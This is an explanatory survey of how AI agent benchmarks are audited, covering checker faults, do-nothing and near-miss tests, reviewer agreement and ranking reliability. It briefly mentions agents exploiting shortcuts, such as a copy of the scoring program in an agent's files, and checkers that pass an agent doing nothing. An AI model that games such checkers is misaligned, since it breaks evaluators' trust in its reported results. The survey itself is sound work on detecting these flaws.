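One Terminal-Bench 2 task requires the agent to set up a virtual machine that another program can control through the keyboard. The test checks for the control channel only at one file path, which the instruction never mentions. According to the answer key for MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images, Fra Angelico painted his *Annunciation* for a royal palace, but he painted it for a convent. A task from Toolathlon, an agent benchmark, calls for three researchers, but its checker checks for only two of the names.

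Wang and colleagues compared the agent's findings with people's findings in several ways. In the table, a strict match means the two findings describe the same underlying fault, and a loose match also includes partial overlap.

| Comparison | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Found, of 21 problems that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had fixed | 67% | 81% |
| Found, of 24 known problems in BixBench (biology) | 63% | 79% |
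| Found, of 12 known problems in ScienceAgentBench | 83% | 92% |
| Confirmed by reviewers, of 56 major findings | 73% | 91% |
| Confirmed by reviewers, of 30 minor findings | 63% | 83% |

The first three rows show recall with Claude Opus 4.6. For Terminal-Bench 2, the agent also read records of earlier attempts at the tasks. This result is the most convincing, because the maintainers had chosen their corrections without seeing the audit. However, the 21 problems exclude two tasks where the maintainers fixed memory shortages. Counting these as misses lowers the strict recall from 67% to 61%.

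The last two rows measure precision, since the reviewers read only tasks the agent flagged. One finding they rejected was the agent's objection that a Toolathlon checker accepted only a link to a personal copy of some software when the task called for an official source.

If the 73% precision applied to every major finding, about 19% of the tasks would have a confirmed major problem instead of 25.7%. Problems the agent missed would raise this figure. But the reviewers' sample came from 12 well-known benchmarks, so the precision may not apply elsewhere. In ClinBench, a medical benchmark, the agent reported major problems in 195 of 200 tasks. One fault could affect the whole benchmark, or the agent could have misunderstood it in the same way each time. Reading a few tasks from each such benchmark would show which explanation is correct.

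The agent also seems to miss many flaws. It reported major problems in only 21 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 4%, and minor ones in another 36. OpenAI's partial audit had already found material flaws in about 16% of the full set. The two audits defined a serious flaw differently, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

An audit costs about 60 cents per task, so auditing the 1,040 tasks from ClawEnvKit would cost around $620. That is nearly eight times what it cost to generate them, but still far cheaper than having experts read them all.

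The audit of all 168 benchmarks used only the files that define each task. On eight benchmarks, Wang and colleagues also gave the agent records of earlier attempts, which helped it find more major problems. Among the tasks it rated as major with the records in seven of these benchmarks, it had rated an average of only 53% as major without them. Reviewers checked 25 of the major findings it made with records for SWE-bench Verified and confirmed 92% under the strict standard.

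## Checks by running the task and by human review

Rules and model judges examine a task without completing it. A developer can also have a program, an agent or a person attempt the task, and then look at what the checker reports. The table uses the clinic task to show what each kind of attempt proves.

| Attempt | Clinic example | If the checker accepts it | If the checker rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
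| Reference solution | Move the meeting to Tuesday at 14:00 and email all four dentists | At least one solution passes | The solution, the environment or the checker is faulty |
| Doing nothing | Change nothing and send nothing | The checker rewards no work, unless waiting was the task | The checker requires at least some work |
| Near-miss | Email only three of the dentists | The checker is too lenient | The checker catches this mistake, but may miss others |
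| Equivalent solution | Delete the meeting and create it again at the right time | The checker allows this alternative, but may reject others | The checker is too strict |
| An agent's or a person's own attempt | Whatever they decide to do | They did the task or got around the checker | They made a mistake or the task is faulty |

### Replaying the reference solution

Replaying a reference solution takes little more work than starting the environment, so a developer can do it for every task. If the checker accepts the solution, the task can be completed. But the answer may still be wrong. If the generator wrote 15:00 into both the reference solution and the checker, the clinic task would pass this test with the wrong hour.

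The checker may also reject correct work that differs from the reference solution, and agents often solve tasks differently. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, compares the commands in successful runs with those in the reference solutions. The median overlap, meaning the number of commands in both divided by the number in either, was only 21.4%.

A replay also tests only the tools that the solution uses. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a tool in the AgentDojo benchmark that includes a car rental's end time in its confirmation but never saves that time. A reference solution that doesn't rent a car would still pass. To find such defects, the researchers inserted extra actions into existing solutions, such as suspending a customer's phone line just before the step that adds mobile data.

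A checker can reject a reference solution because of a fault in the task or in the setup used to run it. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) replayed the solutions to 66 Terminal-Bench tasks on their own computers. Twenty-two failed, ten gave no verdict, and one environment didn't build. They excluded these 33 tasks instead of calling them faulty, because their own setup could have been the cause. They also ran 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times each, and the verdict on two of them changed between identical runs. A developer should therefore replay each solution more than once, on the same system that the agents will use.

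### Doing nothing and nearly succeeding

Zhang and colleagues needed reliable existing checkers to compare with Veritas, a system that writes checkers. They tested the checkers for 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. A program made near-misses from each reference solution by removing a step or slightly changing a value, and equivalents by adding something harmless, such as an extra lookup.

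| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The checker gave the right verdict on every attempt | 89 |
| It rejected doing nothing but accepted at least one near-miss | 33 |
| Its database comparison could not tell doing nothing from success | 24 |

On the 33 tasks in the middle row, the checkers caught an average of 53% of the near-misses, so an agent that skipped a required step would have passed about half the time.

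The 24 tasks in the last row are all airline tasks whose reference solutions leave the database unchanged. On 23 of them, an agent that did nothing got full marks. Zhu and colleagues had found this flaw in the original τ-bench, where an agent that did nothing also passed 6% of the retail tasks. A checker for such a task could require the agent to look up the relevant rule and explain the refusal to the customer.

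*SentinelBench* has agents wait for an event, such as a certain email. In 20 of its 100 tasks the event never happens, and the right response is to do nothing. An agent that only waits should pass those 20, so its score is a useful baseline for other agents.

No τ²-bench checker rejected an equivalent solution, but the equivalent solutions only added an extra lookup, which is an easy case. *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on programming the rules of games, is stricter. Its checkers must accept a second correct program with the same behavior and reject a program with common mistakes. For each ability the task tests, they must also reject a version without that ability.

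Someone has to confirm that a near-miss is actually wrong. For Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues produced 133 altered results by cutting reference solutions short or damaging their output. The checkers accepted 44 of these, but inspection showed that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, for example because the deleted line only printed a message. The other ten revealed gaps in the checkers. Even a checker that handles all such attempts correctly may still fail on attempts nobody thought to test.

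### Running several agents

Agents try things that a task's author didn't expect, so running a task can reveal problems that reading it misses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised set of programming tasks, checked its 731 tasks in both ways. In the first audit, a model read each task's instruction, tests and reference solution, and a person reviewed its findings. This flagged 161 tasks. In the second, four agent setups attempted every task, and a model judge decided whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first audit had not flagged.

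Only 15 tasks were on both lists. If the lists were independent, they would overlap by about 12 tasks (161 × 54 / 731). Running the tasks therefore found mostly different problems from reading them. Neither audit found everything, since the developers eventually repaired or removed 480 tasks.

Reviewers also need to read the transcripts of successful runs. For *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of healthcare tasks, the developers run several agents on each task and read the transcripts before accepting it. They send the task back if an agent found a shortcut, such as a copy of the scoring program in its own files, or if several different answers would be reasonable.

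In *SentinelBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each task and a test of success. A program then confirmed that an agent would fail if it stopped before the event or skipped a required action. The researchers attempted most of the tasks themselves and repeatedly ran agents on the full set.

The runs revealed faults that the program had missed. One task asked the agent to report any message about failures in a payment system, but the background messages included complaints about a broken checkout page, which an agent could reasonably have reported. The researchers replaced the messages and warn that the remaining errors are most likely on paths that nobody has tried.

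### When every agent fails

When every agent fails a task, the failures alone don't show whether the task is too hard, impossible or wrongly checked.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 later needed repairs, although people and models had reviewed the tasks and looked for ways to cheat before release. Five of the 28 had success rates of 15% or less, which rose above 50% after repairs, mostly to the checkers. Agents had often solved these five tasks, but the checkers had rejected their work. Nineteen of the 28 were labelled "hard".

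Time limits can also make a task look harder than it is. In the repaired version, more than half of the failed runs ran out of time. Giving agents a longer limit, as Buchanan and colleagues did in a separate experiment, helps distinguish slow agents from those that can't do the task.

Proving that a task is impossible takes evidence other than agents' failed attempts. In *Vero* (2026), agents write programs and prove that the programs meet a specification. An agent can instead submit a proof that no program could meet it, and a computer checks the proof. Most office tasks have no formal specification, but an exhaustive search can sometimes show that one is impossible. In the clinic task, a program could check all 40 working hours of the next week. If the four dentists were never free together, the task would be impossible.

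### Having a person complete the task

Reviewers who only read a task can approve a request that turns out to be unworkable. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) sets a demanding standard here. It has 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from several applications. People wrote about 90% of them. Each task goes through three stages of review:

1. A coding agent writes tests for the scoring program.
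2. Two people independently complete the whole task. They check whether the environment contains what they need and whether the scoring covers the intended result.
3. Several agents attempt the task, and their runs reveal solutions and loopholes that the author didn't expect.

The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, so the second stage alone needs roughly 350 hours of work (2 × 108 × 1.6). The reviewers look for false passes and false failures. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route and the checker tests only the stops along the way, a driving route would pass.

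The developers also asked a language model for task ideas. These often included unrealistic files or combined unrelated operations. They also failed to allow for other valid solutions, a fault that a second person can expose just by solving the task differently from its author.

If a person completes a task, it is possible with the information and operations that person had. These should be the same as the agent's, because someone who opens a clinic's calendar in an ordinary application may be able to do things the agent's tools don't allow. A person may also fail because of inexperience or a mistake, so someone else should try the task before the developer rejects it.

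### What a retention rate shows

Developers often report how many tasks passed their checks. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write 188 tasks for a simulated phone belonging to one persona, Jordan Avery. In one task, the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent being tested has to work out the restaurant from past reservations and ask for the time and number of guests.

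Eight reviewers then refined the tasks, and two more people carried them out on the phone. This left 130 tasks, or 69% of the drafts. The 31% that were dropped probably included some sound tasks, because the reviewers also removed duplicates and adjusted the mix of apps. They repaired other tasks, for instance by adding past events when the evidence for a preference was too weak. They also tried to choose details that differed from an app's default setting, so that an agent couldn't pass by accepting the default.

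In *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote tasks in which some tools malfunction, but the agent can still reach the answer by retrying or checking another source.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Raw tasks | 2,610 |
| Candidates after screening and a cap | 1,250 |
| Kept without substantive changes | 996 |
| Kept after revision | 72 |
| Kept after regeneration | 38 |
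| Removed | 144 |

The final 1,106 tasks are 42% of the raw tasks and 88.5% of the candidates. The lower figure mostly reflects a cap on candidates rather than stricter checking. Tian and colleagues kept at most five candidates for each combination of 84 subtopics and three workflow types. This limited them to 1,260 candidates, so they would have had to drop at least 1,350 raw tasks even if every one had been perfect.

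The later rows show that reviewers revised, regenerated or removed 254 (about 20%) of the 1,250 candidates that had passed the first screening. The review took five people 800 hours in total, or about 38 minutes per candidate. At that rate, reviewing ClawEnvKit's 1,040 tasks would take about 670 hours.

*GameLogicBench* started with about 200 ideas. Of these, 122 passed the technical checks, and 72 of those entered the benchmark. In the last step, people also considered whether a task fit the benchmark's scope and added something new, so the 50 tasks they left out weren't necessarily faulty.

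Discarding 90% of the tasks at random would give a retention rate of only 10% but leave the same share of faulty tasks. Readers learn more from the reasons for removal and the number of faults in a random sample of the remaining tasks than from the retention rate.

### When the reviewers are wrong

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) shows how common these can be. Its generated questions about long criminal, medical and financial case files test memory and reasoning, but don't involve acting in an environment. A program built the facts of each case and computed the answers, and a language model only wrote the text.

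Engineering students checked a sample of 200 questions. Three students answered each question independently without seeing the answer key. The majority matched the key on 173 questions, contradicted it on eight and was unsure on 19. Two different students then answered the other 27 questions, also without the key, and a third settled any disagreement.

| Cause | Majority contradicted the key (8) | Majority was unsure (19) |
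|---|---|---|
| Students' mistake | 6 | 14 |
| Ambiguous question | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong answer key | 0 | 0 |

Deleting all 27 questions would have discarded 20 sound ones. Most of the deleted questions would also have been difficult, because mistakes were most common where the students had to combine several pieces of evidence.

The result doesn't prove the questions are free of faults. In a separate rating, at least two of the three students flagged eight questions as ambiguous, in addition to the seven in the table. Together, these 15 questions make up 7.5% of the sample. The students also saw only the entries that supported each answer, 4.3 on average, so they couldn't have noticed a contradiction elsewhere in the file. Finally, a program computed these keys from known facts. When a generator writes the key itself, a disagreement is more likely to mean the key is wrong.

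### What reviewers need

For the clinic task, reviewers need the calendar, the contact list and the agent's tools as well as the instruction. They should work out the answer before they see the checker, because it is easy to agree with a time the checker already gives.

At least one reviewer has to be able to read both languages. If people also attempt the task in each language, a different person should do each version, because someone who has already solved it in English can complete the Chinese version without understanding it.

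The reviewer's expertise matters too. Buchanan and colleagues used models to audit 34 tasks from an early version of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from many benchmarks, and a separate team then reviewed all 34 by hand. The team confirmed that 12 of the 14 tasks the models flagged were faulty. It also found faults the models had missed, including a wrong answer to a biology question. An office manager may be a better judge of the clinic task than a software engineer, who might not know how dentists schedule patients.

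### Reporting agreement

Reviewers can agree often just because they accept nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose that two reviewers each accept 90 of 100 tasks. They both accept 85 and both reject five, so they agree on 90%. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, well below the raw agreement of 90%. They also agree on only five of the 15 tasks that at least one of them rejected.

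Tian and colleagues had two people independently review each of 200 tasks, and the pairs agreed on 91.5% before discussion. The figure covers both the decision about the task and the type of malfunction, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often each reviewer chose each option. In their process, a second reviewer sees tasks that passed the first review but have unclear wording or another complication, so a sound task that the first reviewer wrongly rejected might never get a second opinion.

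Reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong. In the Terminal-Bench audit, two AI auditors largely agreed on how to classify the tasks (kappa 0.80). But measured against the final list of repairs, the audit had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. These figures are consistent with the audit flagging 35 tasks, 20 of which were among the 28 that the maintainers repaired.

A useful report gives the count for each combination of reviewers' decisions before discussion, and explains how the developer chose the tasks, what the reviewers could see, and who settled disagreements.

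### How many tasks to audit

An audit of a sample leaves more uncertainty than a single percentage suggests. If reviewers find a share p of n randomly chosen tasks acceptable, the 95% Wilson interval for the whole benchmark is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Reviewers in AgentSynth rated 87 out of 100 tasks acceptable for feasibility and realism. The 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 92%, so the share of unacceptable tasks could be anywhere from 8% to 21%. To narrow the margin to three percentage points either way, reviewers would have to read about 480 tasks.

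A benchmark can contain faulty tasks even if reviewers find none in a sample. If a share e of the tasks is faulty, a random sample of 100 contains no faulty ones with probability (1 − e)¹⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when e is about 3%, so a benchmark of 1,000 tasks could still have around 30 faulty ones. If reviewers notice only 70% of the faulty tasks in the sample, that 3% rises to about 4.2%.

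Samples within difficulty tiers, such as the 16 or so tasks per level in AgentSynth's review, are even less informative. If reviewers accept 14 of 16 tasks in a tier, the interval for the acceptance rate runs from 64% to 97%. If they find no faults in 16 tasks, the fault rate could still be about 17%. A difference between 15 acceptable tasks in one tier and 12 in another would be weak evidence that the tiers differ, since a gap at least this large would occur about a third of the time if they were equally good (Fisher's exact test).

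These calculations assume a random sample, so they don't apply to an audit of only the tasks that agents failed.

### An order of checks

The following order puts the cheaper checks first. It is a synthesis from these studies, and none of them tested it as a whole.

1. Apply fixed rules to every task and remove duplicates.
2. Run the reference solution, an agent that does nothing, several near-misses and at least one truly different correct solution.
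3. Give a model judge the task's files and ask it narrow questions.
4. Run several agents more than once, and read successful runs as well as failed ones.
5. Have people complete the doubtful tasks and a random sample of the others, with a bilingual reviewer for each pair of instructions.
6. After the last edit, repeat the first two steps and audit a new random sample.

The last step needs a new sample because the reviewers have already corrected the tasks in the earlier sample, so those tasks no longer represent the rest.

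The next table shows which faults each check can detect. "Partly" means the check catches only some cases or depends on someone reading the results closely.

| Fault | Rules | Reference solution | Doing nothing, near-misses and equivalents | Model judge | Several agents | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file or tool | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Wrong answer in the checker | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
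| Checker accepts incorrect work | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Checker rejects correct work | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Ambiguous instruction | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Instructions that differ between languages | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, if bilingual |
| Duplicate tasks | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
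| A request nobody would make | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Misleading difficulty tier | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |

No single check covers every row. A wrong answer in the key is especially hard to find, because a reference solution with the same error will pass. A program that computes the answer from the data can help, as can a person who works out the answer without seeing the key.

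Developers may also want to discard easy tasks. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) discards any web task that an agent solves on its first attempt. Selecting tasks that agents fail tends to raise the share of faulty ones, but a second person then confirms in the live application that each remaining task is possible, which removes many of those faults. A filter for easy tasks belongs between the fourth and fifth steps above.

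The cheapest runs are worth repeating after release. Of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks that needed repairs, 12 had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. *Incident-Arena* (2026), in which agents repair failing software services, reruns both the reference solution and an agent that does nothing in every experiment. This makes it possible to see whether a change has stopped the reference solution from working before blaming the agents.

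## Whether imperfect tasks can still rank agents correctly

Some faulty tasks will remain in a benchmark even after careful checking. How much harm they do depends on what people use the scores for.

| Use of the benchmark | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|
| Absolute score | This agent can complete 72% of office tasks |
| Ranking of agents | Agent A is better than agent B |
| Comparison between subgroups | This agent is worse in Chinese than in English |

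Faulty tasks distort absolute scores, as the score formula showed. Developers who generate tasks often argue that the ranking is still correct because every agent faces the same faults.

*Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) was an early test of whether generated data can rank models correctly, using six models and three simple language tasks. The models wrote test data, then attempted both that data and real data. For requests about air travel, scores on the two typically differed by about 24 points out of 100, but the rank correlation was 0.94, which with six models means that two adjacent models swapped places.

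The ranking was less stable when models had to find political names in text. The rank correlation was 0.71 when only complete names counted, but 0.20 when partial matches also earned credit. Six models are too few for precise correlations, but the results show that large errors in the scores only sometimes change the ranking much.

### The argument that faults cancel out

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, the paper that introduced BenchMaker, expresses the defence as a formula. Suppose that a share K of the tasks is faulty, that agents A and B succeed on shares θ_A and θ_B of the sound tasks, and that both pass a faulty task with the same probability p. Then

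observed gap = [(1 − K)θ_A + Kp] − [(1 − K)θ_B + Kp] = (1 − K)(θ_A − θ_B).

The better agent stays ahead, but its lead shrinks. For the ranking to be right, three things have to be true:

1. The faulty tasks don't favor either agent.
2. The benchmark has enough tasks to detect the smaller gap.
3. The agents' order on the sound tasks is also their order in real use.

The paper concludes that faulty labels don't affect the statistical significance of a ranking, because K cancels out of its test statistic. But K still lowers the observed gap, so a real difference is harder to detect. Suppose agent A succeeds on 80% of sound tasks and agent B on 75%. On 1,000 sound tasks, the paper's test gives a typical p-value of about 0.004. If 30% of the tasks are impossible, the scores fall to 56% and 52.5%, and the p-value rises to about 0.06. The developer would need about 2,900 tasks to bring it back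 to 0.004.

The first premise can also fail. If the agents pass faulty tasks at different rates, p_A and p_B, the formula becomes

observed gap = (1 − K)(θ_A − θ_B) + K(p_A − p_B).

Suppose 10% of the tasks are faulty and agent A leads agent B by five percentage points on the rest. B overtakes A overall only if its pass rate on the faulty tasks is more than 45 points higher than A's. If A's lead is one point, B needs a gap of just over nine points. A checker that rejects unusual solutions could easily cause a gap that size if A finds such solutions more often than B.

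The corrected GAIA translations provide some evidence from real agents. Although the corrections raised scores by 11 to 33 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro was first or tied for first in four of the five languages before the corrections and in all five afterward. In Hindi, however, Claude Opus 4.6 moved from last of the three models to second.

### BenchMaker's agreement with human-written benchmarks

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* provides the most impressive evidence that imperfect tasks can still rank agents correctly. The researchers tested 21 models on BenchMaker's language-understanding questions and on MMLU-Pro, a human-written benchmark covering the same subjects. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.969, where 1 would mean that they lie exactly on a rising straight line. The correlation was 0.931 for math and 0.946 for commonsense questions.

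The math results also show how much wrong answer keys matter. The middle column is a model judge's score for the keys, scaled so that human-written problems score 1.

| Version of the generator | Answer keys | Correlation with human-written problems |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.692 | 0.654 |
| With steps to increase variety | 0.660 | 0.780 |
| With checks while writing | 0.928 | 0.792 |
| With disputed keys resolved | 0.987 | 0.851 |
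| With hard examples | 0.971 | 0.895 |
| Full system | 0.922 | 0.931 |

Checking the questions during writing made the answer keys much more accurate but barely changed the correlation, as expected if wrong keys had lowered all models' scores about equally. The last two steps made the keys slightly less accurate but improved the correlation, probably because harder questions separate the models more clearly.

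A high Pearson correlation does not show whether absolute scores match. If every model scored 15 points higher on the generated questions, the correlation would be the same.

### Questions based on documents

*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) describes a way to generate questions from a source text. A program divides a document into sections, and a model picks topics from each section and writes one question per topic. The researchers used passages from 12 question-answering datasets so they could compare models' results on the generated questions with their results on questions people had written about the same passages. They tried 13 generators and a pooled set of questions from five of them. The table shows the rank correlation between the two sets of results for some of these.

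| Generator | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Five models pooled | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The paper's headline figure is 0.91, but the pooled set reached only 0.61 on open-ended questions, which agent tasks resemble more closely. GPT-4.1 mini's long questions were so detailed that almost every model scored near 100%, leaving hardly any differences in score to rank them by.

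In a second test, the researchers used textbooks to recreate six subjects from MMLU-Pro. Scores on the recreated questions had a rank correlation of 0.83 and a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with MMLU-Pro scores. The researchers read 120 of the questions and found a fault in the question or answer of nine (7.5%). Reviewers found the same share of faults in BenchMaker's questions, but its scores agreed with MMLU-Pro much more closely. The comparison suggests that the share of faults is a poor guide to whether a ranking is right, although the studies used different models and calculated the correlations differently.

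### Why a wide range of ability makes agreement easy

A correlation depends on which models the researchers include. Suppose that a model's score on each of two benchmarks is its ability plus an independent error, and that the errors are equally large on both. The expected correlation is then

variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of error).

| Standard deviation of ability | Standard deviation of error | Correlation |
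|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 4 points | 0.96 |
| 8 points | 4 points | 0.80 |
| 4 points | 4 points | 0.50 |

The benchmarks are equally good in all three rows. Only the range of models differs.

BenchMaker's 21 models ranged from Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, to DeepSeek-V3. Almost any test would rank these two correctly. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested BenchMaker again without the weakest models and found an average correlation with MMLU-Pro of only 0.68. The new test also used several generators, and 50 questions per subject instead of 500. In the original study, cutting the questions from 500 to 125 had lowered the correlation from 0.969 to 0.898. Extrapolating gives roughly 0.8 for 50 questions, so the smaller size probably explains much of the drop, but not all.

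The reading tests by Gill and colleagues fit the same pattern. On the human-written DROP questions, the five models' scores spanned 24 points, and the models ranked in the same order on the generated version. On CondaQA, the scores spanned only 11 points. GPT-4o was last on the human-written questions and first on the generated ones, and the rank correlation between the two versions comes to −0.3.

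Two rankings can correlate highly and still disagree near the top. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in a company. Its ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, but a Sonnet model was second on the benchmark and fifth on the real changes. Ranking the models by price alone put 67% of pairs in the right order, so a developer should judge a benchmark's agreement against a simple baseline like this one.

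Adding tasks helps when ranking errors come from chance. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables, includes a proof that the expected disagreement between two independent benchmarks falls exponentially as they grow, at a rate that depends on the two models that are hardest to tell apart. Reliably ranking two leading agents with almost equal ability could still take a very large number of tasks.

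### Results from tasks with retrieval and tools

Neither BenchMaker nor Majurski and Matuszek tested agents. In a question-answering test, every model sees the same text, so a wrong answer key affects them all similarly. Agents take different routes through an environment, so a broken tool harms only those that use it. Their scores also depend on the scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that raw scores mix a model's ability with the effects of its test conditions.

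Evidence from systems that search for information is mixed. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared five language models that answered questions using retrieved documents. Their rankings on generated and human-written questions differed substantially, and some rank correlations were negative. In *AgentSearchBench* (2026), which tests methods for finding a suitable agent for a request, the methods scored lower on realistic requests but kept their relative order.

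### Does the generator have an advantage?

A model that writes a benchmark may do unusually well on it. Maheshwari and colleagues measured this with a "bias factor", which compares how far a model scores above the average on its own data with how far it does so on other models' data. They concluded that this bias occurs in small models but not in large ones.

Their figures support this only for the Mixtral family, where the smaller model had a bias factor of 0.061 and the larger one 0.016. In the GPT family, the larger model had the higher factor. The published average for the larger Llama model, −0.095, is the sum of its six results. The correct average is about −0.016, higher than the smaller Llama model's.

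Yuan and colleagues found a clearer advantage for models on benchmarks they had generated themselves. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, and compared this ratio on the model's own benchmark and on a human-written one. Across seven models, the ratio was higher on the model's own benchmark by an average of 0.103 for math and 0.058 for language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, the advantage in math is about six percentage points.

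To find the cause of the advantage, they changed one part of the benchmark at a time. In one test, a generator reworded human-written questions. In another, the generator supplied the questions and OpenAI's o3-mini supplied the answers. In a third, the generator wrote a new answer key for human-written questions. Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the advantage in math and 80% in language understanding, and wording mattered least.

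A wrong answer key favors the model that wrote it, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose model A answers a question with 880 in 90% of attempts and 826 in 10%, while model B does the reverse. Two attempts by the same model agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but an attempt by A agrees with one by B only 18% of the time. Each model therefore does much better with its own key, whichever answer is correct. This advantage has the same effect as a higher pass rate on faulty tasks, so it can change a ranking.

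A larger benchmark doesn't solve this problem. When Yuan and colleagues pooled questions from several generators and increased the number per subject from 50 to 200, the remaining advantage stayed at about 0.021. Increasing the number of generators from three to seven reduced it from 0.031 to 0.008. Their full method also has the generators reword one another's questions and recheck their own answer keys against the other models' answers. It raised BenchMaker's correlation with MMLU-Pro from 0.68 to 0.83 and used about 30% more tokens.

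The human-written benchmarks were also biased. A statistical test suggested that two of the seven generators had seen the math benchmark during training, and four had seen the language understanding benchmark. Those models looked worse on generated questions partly because their scores on the human-written ones were too high. So when a generated benchmark and a human-written one give different results, the error may be in the human-written one.

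A model's advantage on tasks it wrote is larger when it also grades the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in several languages, translate all the texts and rate the translations. Each model ranked itself first on average over four translations into English from languages such as Bemba and Aymara. When an independent program rated the translations instead, the advantage on a model's own texts was only slightly smaller for GPT-4.1 but about a sixth as large for Claude.

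The researchers also tried chat prompts. In English and Korean, which the models know well, the bias nearly disappeared for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 favored itself about as much as it did in Bemba. The researchers' claim that the bias nearly disappears in these two languages therefore holds for only two of the three models. All three ranked three weaker open models in the same order, so a generator can still give a useful ranking of models that are clearly different from one another and from itself.

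None of these studies involved agent tasks. Using a program to compute the answer key from the data would remove much of the advantage, because the key would no longer contain the generator's mistakes. Models related to the generator may also benefit if they make the same mistakes, but the studies didn't measure this separately. A developer could test for both effects by having two unrelated generators write tasks from the same templates and running the same agents on both sets. If each generator's family does better on its own tasks, the developer should use both sets.

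### Failed runs that weren't the agent's fault

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five established benchmarks had recorded as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently read each agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. They assigned one of four labels:

- **Agent failure** means that the agent didn't complete the task.
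- **Checker error** means that it did, but the checker rejected the result.
- **Broken task** covers impossible instructions, outdated answers and failures of the environment.
- **Unclear** means that the records weren't sufficient to decide.

For agent failures, the models also recorded a cause. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels. The 104 included all 74 runs for which the models had given different labels or causes.

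| Benchmark | Runs | Agent failure | Checker error | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 81.3% | 10.7% | 4.7% | 3.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the recorded failures were wrong (95% confidence interval: 10% to 22%). In one WebArena run, the agent listed the right five books and was still marked as failing. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. In AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA.

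The labels involved some judgment. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of wrong failures ranged from 7.7% for the Claude model to 20.2% for one of the human groups. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found eight checker errors instead of 14.

The 15.3% figure doesn't apply to other agents. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct work. Out of 100 tasks, an agent that correctly completes 80 gets 28 recorded failures, of which eight (29%) are wrong. An agent that correctly completes 30 gets 73 recorded failures, of which three (4%) are wrong. The same checker therefore causes a larger share of the stronger agent's failures.

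Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they can't say how often the benchmarks accepted incorrect work. They also didn't test generated tasks. Their main results compare benchmarks rather than agents, so the audit doesn't show whether faults affect all agents equally. It does suggest that some groups of tasks have more faults than others, although the samples are small. Finding no errors in 24 WorkArena runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 12%.

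### Faults concentrated in one language or tier

Uneven faults are most harmful when someone compares groups of tasks. Impossible tasks in one language can create a gap, as in the example of 72% in English and 64% in Chinese, even when the agent is equally good in both. The same can happen with difficulty tiers, because impossible tasks tend to be labeled "hard".

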